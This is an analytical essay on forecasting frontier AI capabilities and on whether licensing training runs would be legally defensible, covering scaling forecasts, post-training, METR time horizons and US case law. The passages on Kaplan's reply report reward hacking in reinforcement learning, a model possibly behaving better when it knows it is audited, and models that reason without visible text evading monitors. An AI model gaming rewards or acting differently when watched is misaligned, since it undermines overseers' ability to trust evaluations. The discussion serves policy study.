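Extra seeds improve forecasts of the average result. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained several models at most sizes and averaged their scores, which gave a mean error of 3.3 points in their main set of forecasts. When they used only the original seed at each size, the error rose to 10.2 points. But a developer usually trains only one model at full size, and cannot tell from an average whether that model will have the ability. A regulator reading an application should therefore ask how many seeds the developer tried, and treat a single pilot run without the ability as weak evidence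 that the full-size model will lack it.

### From small models to frontier runs

When researchers used the training compute of smaller models to forecast larger ones, the largest model they tested used about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in several licensing proposals. Small models are still useful because researchers can train hundreds of them to see how often an ability appears, which would be unaffordable with frontier models. A small experiment can also disprove a general claim. Zhao and colleagues have shown that a predictable loss does not guarantee a predictable ability, and this finding holds even if larger models behave differently.

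Small experiments cannot show how common the problem is at the frontier. Some of the unpredictability may come from small models being harder to train well. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings. For models with 134 million parameters, 28.1% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 7.9% for models with 4 million. Larger models also learned the simple copying task every time. Frontier models may therefore be quite consistent in abilities that much smaller models already have, but still vary in their most advanced abilities. Nobody has done enough full-size runs to know.

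Most of the experiments also stop before post-training, which can change the scores, as Krajewski and colleagues warn. Few involve agents that use tools over many steps. A forecast that leaves out post-training and tool use may be accurate for the base model but still miss much of what the released system can do.

Unlike academic researchers, developers can train a series of smaller models with the same data and methods as the planned model, and can see the results of their own earlier frontier runs. Their forecasts may therefore be better than the academic results suggest, particularly for abilities that their smaller models already show. To find out, someone would have to compare the forecasts developers made before frontier runs with what the finished models could do.

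## Forecasts and outcomes in real frontier training runs

Developers rarely publish what they expect from a frontier model before they train it, so outsiders can check few of their forecasts. The best documented is still OpenAI's 2023 forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI accurately predicted what it set out to predict, but developers have since changed how they make models, so the same kind of forecast would now reveal less about the finished model.

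### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI described two forecasts in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the first, its researchers trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. They measured each model's loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which they had kept out of the training data, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative so that loss falls as C grows. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began but used no results from it, so it could have made the same prediction in a licence application before training started.

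The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was similar to the one Krajewski and colleagues later used for other tests. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which would have mattered most to a regulator worried about new abilities. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training finished. It reported that the forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

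OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed, on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a bet and its outcome, and has to judge whether taking the bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it got almost every question right.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar forecast for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The small runs used up to 10²² FLOP and the final run used 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3,800 times as much. Meta first forecast the model's loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge, a school science test, and then converted that loss into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low. Schaeffer and colleagues found the test's individual questions hard to predict, so this result suggests that a total score can be more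 predictable than its parts. But Meta based the conversion partly on its older Llama 2 models, which were larger than the models in the small runs and could already answer many such questions. It would have had no such models to use in forecasting a new ability.

Forecasting methods like these did not prevent disappointments. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI's model, code-named Orion and later released as GPT-4.5, improved on its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Orion's loss missed its forecast, or whether the loss matched the forecast but the model's abilities fell short.

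### What post-training adds

By then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of these "reasoning models".

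Figures from December 2026 show how little of this gain appears in pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses alongside OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the numbers, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

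| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
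| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses can be compared only within one company, because each company measures them on its own data. o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, three times the gap between Anthropic's best released and best unreleased models. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's August model likewise had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Over several years, though, ability has risen as loss has fallen, and at both companies the model with the lowest loss has the highest score.

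If post-training can add so much, a regulator might prefer to know the most anyone could get from a given amount of pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected the scores of about 5,000 models on six tests and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. Many of these models shared a base model and differed only in their post-training. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models would exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test.

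They then checked whether these ceilings lasted by fitting them to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the next period scored below them. If a ceiling still held, 98% would. On four of the tests, the share was within two percentage points of that. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in following instructions, too many of the newer models scored above the ceiling. Base models also score furthest below the ceiling on those tests, so better post-training has more room to help.

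A ceiling is more useful to a regulator than an average because it indicates what a determined developer could achieve. But the researchers tested these ceilings only about three months ahead, and only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. A ceiling that ignored compute did almost as well, missing the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for those that included it. The ceiling kept moving in mathematics, which resembles hacking because a program can check success in both, making them well suited to reinforcement learning.

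Researchers have begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, reports experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Performance on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as training continued, and the team used the early part of a run to forecast the rest, including for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes of method raised the level at which the curve flattened out, while others only got the model there sooner. A developer could use such a curve to decide whether to continue a run, but would have to start the run to get the curve. The forecast is also for problems like those in the training set, so it may be little help in predicting an ability that nobody set out to teach.

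### Hacking skills that came with coding skills

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic's security researchers wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that they had not explicitly trained the model for this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In an experiment with the same flaws, Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

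Anthropic's statement is about what it trained for, and a company can expect an ability it didn't train for. Anyone who knew about the two successes would have had reason to expect more successes from a stronger model. But two successes are too few to fit a curve to, so an official could not have used them to predict whether the next model would succeed four times or 181.

The Chinese company Moonshot came closer to a controlled test with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model scored 90.5% on a hacking test when trained with that material and 81% when trained without it. The previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the gain (48 of 57.5 points) remained after the removal. Some attack material may have slipped through the filter, but the simplest explanation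 is Anthropic's, that a model that gets much better at programming also gets much better at hacking. An official who read in an application that the developer would exclude all such material could easily have expected a harmless model.

### How well trends in agents' abilities have held up

The non-profit METR measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the pace might have quickened in 2024. The best model then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

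At seven months per doubling, the best model a year later should have managed tasks of

50 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 164 minutes,

or about 2.7 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The long-run trend was therefore too low even by the most cautious reading. Doubling every four months would have given 6.7 hours, which is inside the interval, so the faster pace that METR had mentioned as a possibility was the better guide. In March 2025 it rested on only a handful of models.

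Ajeya Cotra, an experienced forecaster who knew about the speed-up, still guessed too low. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too conservative because of METR's 12-hour result for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, since METR had few tasks that long and had guessed rather than measured how long people would need for many of them.

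METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update describes the difficulty for forecasters: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A forecast for coding therefore cannot be used as a forecast of everything an agent might do.

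People also disagree about why progress sped up, which affects what they should forecast next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, the acceleration may continue to build. A blogger on the long-running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this view, each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times, and neither should expect another from the same source. The available scores are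 too few and too noisy to show which explanation is right.

### The dispute over perplexity as a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing a limit on pretraining loss, the one quantity that developers can forecast well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should adopt this loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. He began by publishing the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own systems. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

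Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits on loss and other measurements that none of them would cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One suggested milestone was a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The case for using loss is that it summarizes general ability in one number and doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before the riskier stage of reinforcement learning, and it may warn them of abilities nobody has thought to test.

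According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, 2026). The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki agrees with the critics of licensing that developers can't tell what comes next, but he concluded that they should stop at an agreed point for that reason.

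On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

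In an article on 4 December replying to Pachocki's essay, Kaplan welcomed the figures, agreed that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and supported shared measures for slowing down. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This is a problem for licensing because officials need an upper bound to rule out a dangerous ability.

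Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. The model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't notice because they don't choose models by pretraining loss. A company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the score, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

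Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any one of them can teach a model to maximise its score rather than do the task as intended. As evidence, Kaplan compared four recent Claude models post-trained at about the same time. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

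Kaplan's first objection is convincing, and OpenAI's own models provide the evidence for it. But it applies only to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too. The evidence for the last objection is much weaker. It comes from four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. Kaplan acknowledged that this evidence was preliminary and conceded, in OpenAI's favor, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

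Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, as Davidmanheim pointed out on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the one that splits it into 500 tokens has a loss of 2.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 700 has a loss of about 1.43. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

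Kaplan proposed tracking loss as an early warning rather than setting a limit on it. The proposal also included a general capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Nearly all of these measures other than loss require a trained model, so they would be of little use in deciding whether to let a run begin.

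### What this means for rules built on pretraining

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators had concentrated on pretraining because it was easier to regulate. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, governments could track the chips and electricity, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of what each run would produce. Regulators would lose these advantages if companies found other ways to improve their models. More companies might reach the frontier by more varied methods, and rules based on training-compute thresholds could miss the source of new abilities. Caputo recommended more transparency from developers and monitoring of other inputs, such as data, new algorithms and the computing power models use when they answer.

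Part of Caputo's case was that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" for lack of data. The steep fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 shows that there was no lasting wall, as Raschka (2026) pointed out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Before that, progress in pretraining had been slow. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. A regulator who had extended OpenAI's loss curve from 2025 would have been badly wrong about 2026, because scaling laws don't predict when a company will find a better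 training recipe.

Caputo was right about compute thresholds, and the problem has grown even though pretraining recovered. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. A rule like Salvador's, which requires permission above that amount, would not have applied to them. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because better methods now matter more than bigger runs. Such a developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

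Experiments by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, indicate how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. They trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed for the same result in 2019. The gain may be different at the frontier because some improvements help only in large runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. For the same reason, a developer's small trial runs can understate how much a new method will help the full-size model.

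Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would bring more models under the rules, but it would not help an official distinguish between two applications for runs of the same size if one will lead to a model like GPT-4o and the other to a model like o3.

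## The argument that licensing before training would be arbitrary

An official with two applications for runs of the same size can't tell from the compute which one will produce the more dangerous model. Opponents of licensing before training build an argument on this difficulty. It has two premises:

1. A refusal has to be connected to evidence that the run is hazardous.
2. Before training, no evidence separates dangerous runs from safe ones.

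If officials cannot tell dangerous training runs from safe ones in advance, their approvals are as arbitrary as their refusals. The argument therefore favours letting runs go ahead only if companies are presumed free to train unless someone shows a reason to stop them. Lawmakers have to decide whether to adopt that presumption, and evidence about scaling cannot settle the question.

### What a weak forecast is worth

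The second premise is too strong. Developers can often forecast gains in abilities that their smaller models already have, though they have much less basis for forecasting new abilities.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further, arguing that some dangerous capabilities may be "fundamentally indeterminate" until training ends, and perhaps afterwards. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds give this some support. But even if the result depends partly on chance, one training plan can still be more likely than another to produce a dangerous model.

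A better objection is that a weak forecast would mostly raise false alarms. Take an invented case in which companies propose 2,000 runs and 5% of them, or 100, would produce a model that crosses some danger line. A forecast catches 70% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It therefore flags 70 dangerous runs and 380 safe ones, and only 70 of the 450 flagged runs, about 16%, are dangerous. A better forecast changes the result as follows:

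| Dangerous runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged runs that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 450 | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 470 | 19% |
| 70% | 5% | 165 | 42% |
| 90% | 5% | 185 | 49% |
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 83% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of flagged runs that are dangerous, while catching more of the dangerous runs barely changes it because there are so few of them. The share also depends on how common dangerous runs are, which nobody knows for frontier models. With the original forecast, it would be 3% if 1 run in 100 were dangerous and 47% if 1 in 5 were.

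If an official refused every flagged run, five out of six refusals would block harmless projects. The forecast still has some value, because a flagged run is eight times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one (16% against 2%). A doctor who gets a positive result from a screening test of this quality orders another test rather than surgery.

Whether to order a hold depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. Suppose a hold costs a company $200 million and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous run. Holding a flagged run is worthwhile if that harm would exceed about $1.3 billion, which is $200 million divided by 0.156, the probability that a flagged run is dangerous. For an unflagged run, the harm would have to exceed about $10.3 billion. Refusing a run altogether might cost $5 billion in lost business. To justify refusing a flagged run, the harm would have to exceed about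 $32 billion.

The forecast is therefore useful only for harms between $1.3 billion and $10.3 billion, because no run is worth holding if the harm is smaller and every run is if it is larger. A model that could help someone start a pandemic could cause damage far above that range, and the calculation would then justify holding all runs of that kind. That rule would treat every applicant alike, so no company could complain that the official had singled it out for no reason.

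Anyone could use this reasoning to justify stopping anything by imagining a large enough disaster. An official would therefore need some evidence that the disaster is a real possibility and that the hold would help prevent it. If a hold prevented only a tenth of the harm, all these thresholds would be ten times higher.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can put probabilities on these harms, so they would object to any such calculation. If they are right, an official has to decide without a figure like 5%, and it matters whether the law allows that.

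### What American law counts as arbitrary

In the United States, a court can cancel a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The best-known test comes from a dispute over seatbelts. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, which the road-safety agency later estimated would save 9,000 lives a year. The agency withdrew the order in 1981. Carmakers planned to fit nearly all new cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

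The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). Justice White's opinion requires an agency to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency still believed that airbags worked but had never considered requiring them alone. By five votes to four, the Court also found that the agency had dismissed automatic seatbelts too quickly, because a detachable belt keeps working automatically unless someone detaches it.

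White accepted that agencies often have to act on incomplete data, and that serious uncertainty can justify withdrawing a safety rule. But an agency cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the available evidence and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

An official who refused a training run outright would find that last requirement awkward, because the best further evidence comes from starting the run. The official would have to explain why a short run under tight security, followed by a test, would not be enough. If the licensing law allowed conditional permits and the official never considered one, the company could make much the same complaint that the insurer State Farm made about the airbags.

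Less than three weeks before the seatbelt ruling, the Court had been far more lenient with the nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed underground, would never leak, though it admitted this was uncertain because water might get in and carry radioactive material out. An appeals court rejected the assumption, but the Supreme Court restored it by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor wrote in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) that the NRC was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges must generally be "at their most deferential".

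O'Connor gave two other reasons, which make the ruling narrower than that phrase suggests. The NRC had made the assumption only for a limited purpose, and it had balanced this optimistic assumption with cautious ones, such as that all the radioactive gases would escape before anyone sealed the store. It had also published the uncertainties and modelled the effects of a leak. The NRC's prediction allowed licensing to continue, whereas a forecast that an AI model will be dangerous would stop a company from training it. The principle should apply to both kinds of prediction, but an AI regulator would need to show work as thorough as the NRC's.

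*Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule 2016) offers the best legal answer to the premise that refusing a license requires evidence about the particular training run. It argues that an agency can have a good reason to decide without having a good reason for one decision over another. In its example, the law required the Secretary of the Interior to say whether a species of lizard was threatened, but nobody had a reliable count of the lizards. Either answer would have lacked support, so judges who insisted on proof could overturn both, and the agency could never finish. The paper adds that when nobody can assign credible probabilities, planning for the worst outcome and hoping for the best are equally rational, unless a statute requires one or the other.

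On this view, Congress could tell a regulator to be cautious about training runs, and the regulator could lawfully refuse a license even if the evidence were evenly balanced. Gersen and Vermeule support their reading by counting 64 Supreme Court decisions since late 1982, in which agencies lost only five times on the ground that they had acted arbitrarily. They concede that the Court's choice of cases may affect the figure, and that agencies did less well in the main appeals court for federal regulation. Their argument is strongest when an agency has only two choices. A regulator that can attach conditions to a license has more than two, so it would find it harder to argue that it had to guess.

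### What changed in 2024

For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still apply the lenient "arbitrary and capricious" test to policy choices that Congress has left to an agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

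If a law required a licence to "develop" a frontier model, judges would decide whether that word covers months of reinforcement learning on a model the company already has. If the law clearly covered such training, they would be much slower to question the regulator's judgement that a particular plan was too risky. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, warns that judges could now either substitute their own policy views for the agency's or start to defer too early.

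The Court has since strengthened the precedent for lenient review. In a 2025 railway case, it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on nearly every part of an environmental review. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes this deference as broader than that in the 1983 ruling on nuclear waste. The law firm Fredrikson notes that the Court again said judges should be "most deferential" to predictive and scientific judgements.

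Lower courts have been less accommodating of new agency rules. Craig (2025) found that they struck these down almost 84% of the time, but treated other decisions, especially orders in individual cases, very differently. Many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without *Loper Bright*. Refusing one company an AI licence would be an order, but the criteria for granting licences would be a rule, so on Craig's figures the criteria are the part of a licensing system most likely to fail in court.

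### Who has to prove what

The same lack of evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. A company that wants a permit to build a reactor has to give the NRC reasonable assurance of safety. A law on AI training could work the same way, letting an official refuse a license because the company had not shown enough about how it would control the risk, even if the official could not show that the model would be dangerous.

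The US Constitution might restrict AI licensing. Mark and Scher examine whether licensing would be a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. If it is, a licensing law would generally have to set clear standards, require quick decisions, let applicants go to court and make the government justify any refusal. Uncertainty would then help the company, because the government would have to make the case for refusing. The lack of a public standard, a complaint about the vetting of finished models in 2026, would also become a legal weakness.

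Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as speech, since engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but probably not model weights, which only give instructions to a machine. No Supreme Court ruling settles either point. They conclude that licensing would probably be lawful anyway, because judges have often upheld limits aimed at what software does. They also point to a 2010 decision that let the government ban people from training terrorist groups without proving that an attack was imminent. They think a court following that decision would more readily accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons as a justification for licensing than the risk of losing control of an AI system.

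A requirement to secure a model's weights should be easier to defend than a limit on the knowledge a model may contain. It regulates how a company protects a file, regardless of the model's output, so a court is less likely to treat it as censorship.

Mark and Scher think slow procedure is the greater obstacle. They argue that Congress would first have to pass a new law, because no agency has clear authority to license AI development. The new regulator would then have to write its criteria. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Getting permission to collect standard information from companies can add 268 days, according to the steps Mark and Scher list, though they give the total as 208. Done one after another, these stages could take almost 17 months, which is longer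 than developers take to replace their leading models, even without counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments.

Criteria based on the abilities of current models would therefore be out of date when they took effect, and a company could reasonably call them arbitrary. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend. There is also an exception for urgent cases, but judges read it narrowly. During the pandemic, one court blocked the government's mask rule for public transport partly because the government had misused the exception.

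Another solution is to put only broad duties in the rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with general principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and closely supervising how companies follow them. More specific rules would come later, as regulators learned more. Broad principles last longer, but they give officials more discretion, which the law on prior restraint is meant to limit. A duty to pass a stated security test would avoid most of this conflict, because it is specific and would not go out of date each time a new model appeared.

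### Grounds for refusal that need no forecast

A refusal does need evidence about the hazard, but the hazard of a training run depends on more than what the model will be able to do. It also depends on who could steal the model, what it can reach during training, and whether anyone would notice a dangerous ability in time. An official can examine these before the run begins. If hired testers broke into the data centre in an afternoon, for example, that would be a rational ground for refusing the run.

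A permit to train can rest on adequate security, a credible plan for testing checkpoints, and the company's agreement that the regulator can stop the run. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in 1961, when it let a company build a reactor before regulators had made a final finding that it was safe. The argument from arbitrariness defeats a licence based on predicting which models will be dangerous, but it is much weaker against one that certifies only that the company is prepared for dangers it didn't predict.

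Critics can fairly reply that such a licence would rarely stop anyone. A rich company with good security and a good test plan would get one even if its model would turn out to be extremely dangerous. The protection would come later, at a hold point, and only if the tests worked and the regulator was willing to act on the results.

Carpenter and Ezell identify other ways AI fits badly with drug-style approval. Unlike a drug, which is a defined product that one company is usually responsible for, an AI model changes through fine-tuning and added software, and several companies may help build and run it. These problems are serious for an approval meant to last, but less serious for permission to carry out one training run, where a single developer usually controls the data centre and the weights.

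The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf raised a related problem in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which is that engineers judge a system's safety for a stated use in stated conditions, and a general-purpose model has neither. Nobody can list everything that millions of users will do with it. During training, however, a developer can state the conditions precisely by naming the staff who may use the model, the tools it may access and the building it stays in. Aviation regulators do something similar when they restrict an experimental aircraft to flying over open water. This approach fails once the company uses the unfinished model across its business, so the permit would also have to limit internal use.

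A government may also be unable to run such a system competently. Guha and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that the usual proposals, including licensing, are feasible with existing technical methods and institutions. Supporters largely accept the point about institutions. *Certified Safe*, the detailed proposal modelled on aircraft certification, calls for serious preparatory work before a government applies approval regulation to frontier models. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise, but think officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If so, a regulator short of experts should begin with security and test plans, which are easier to judge than capability forecasts.

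### Enforcement and the advantage to large companies

A licensing requirement could be rational and still fail because developers ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was new, argue that malicious developers would train without permission. Governments could require data centres to report large customers, but the surveillance would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. Training an image classifier to a given standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, could be trained for under $1 million. In their view, licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

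Critics of licensing before training are right about any fixed level of ability. Patel and Han's experiments suggest a similar fall in the cost of reaching a given level with language models, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold in several licensing proposals. An American licence would also not bind a Chinese developer such as Moonshot. But the cost of being first has stayed high, so a regulator could identify the few companies that reach a new ability first, even if it could not stop others from following. A few years' warning might be worth having, but only if governments acted on it, for example by repairing vulnerable software or preparing for new pathogens.

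Narayanan and Kapoor also object that licences would protect the companies that already lead. If thousands of applications depended on the same few models, one security flaw could affect them all, and a handful of companies would have more influence over what people read and believe. Licensed companies could also use their position to dismiss outside critics as uninformed. A high licensing threshold would exempt small firms, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still have to satisfy a regulator already used to dealing with its rivals. Publishing the security standard and setting a deadline for decisions would reduce the established companies' advantage without removing it.

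### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by regulating the company itself. As an illustration, they suggest rules for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

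Part of the case is that training compute is becoming hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count compute used to produce synthetic data, repeat a failed part of a run, or discover a better design with an earlier model. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because a company could avoid it by not looking for them. Spending is easier to measure, and lawmakers would need to revise a spending limit less often.

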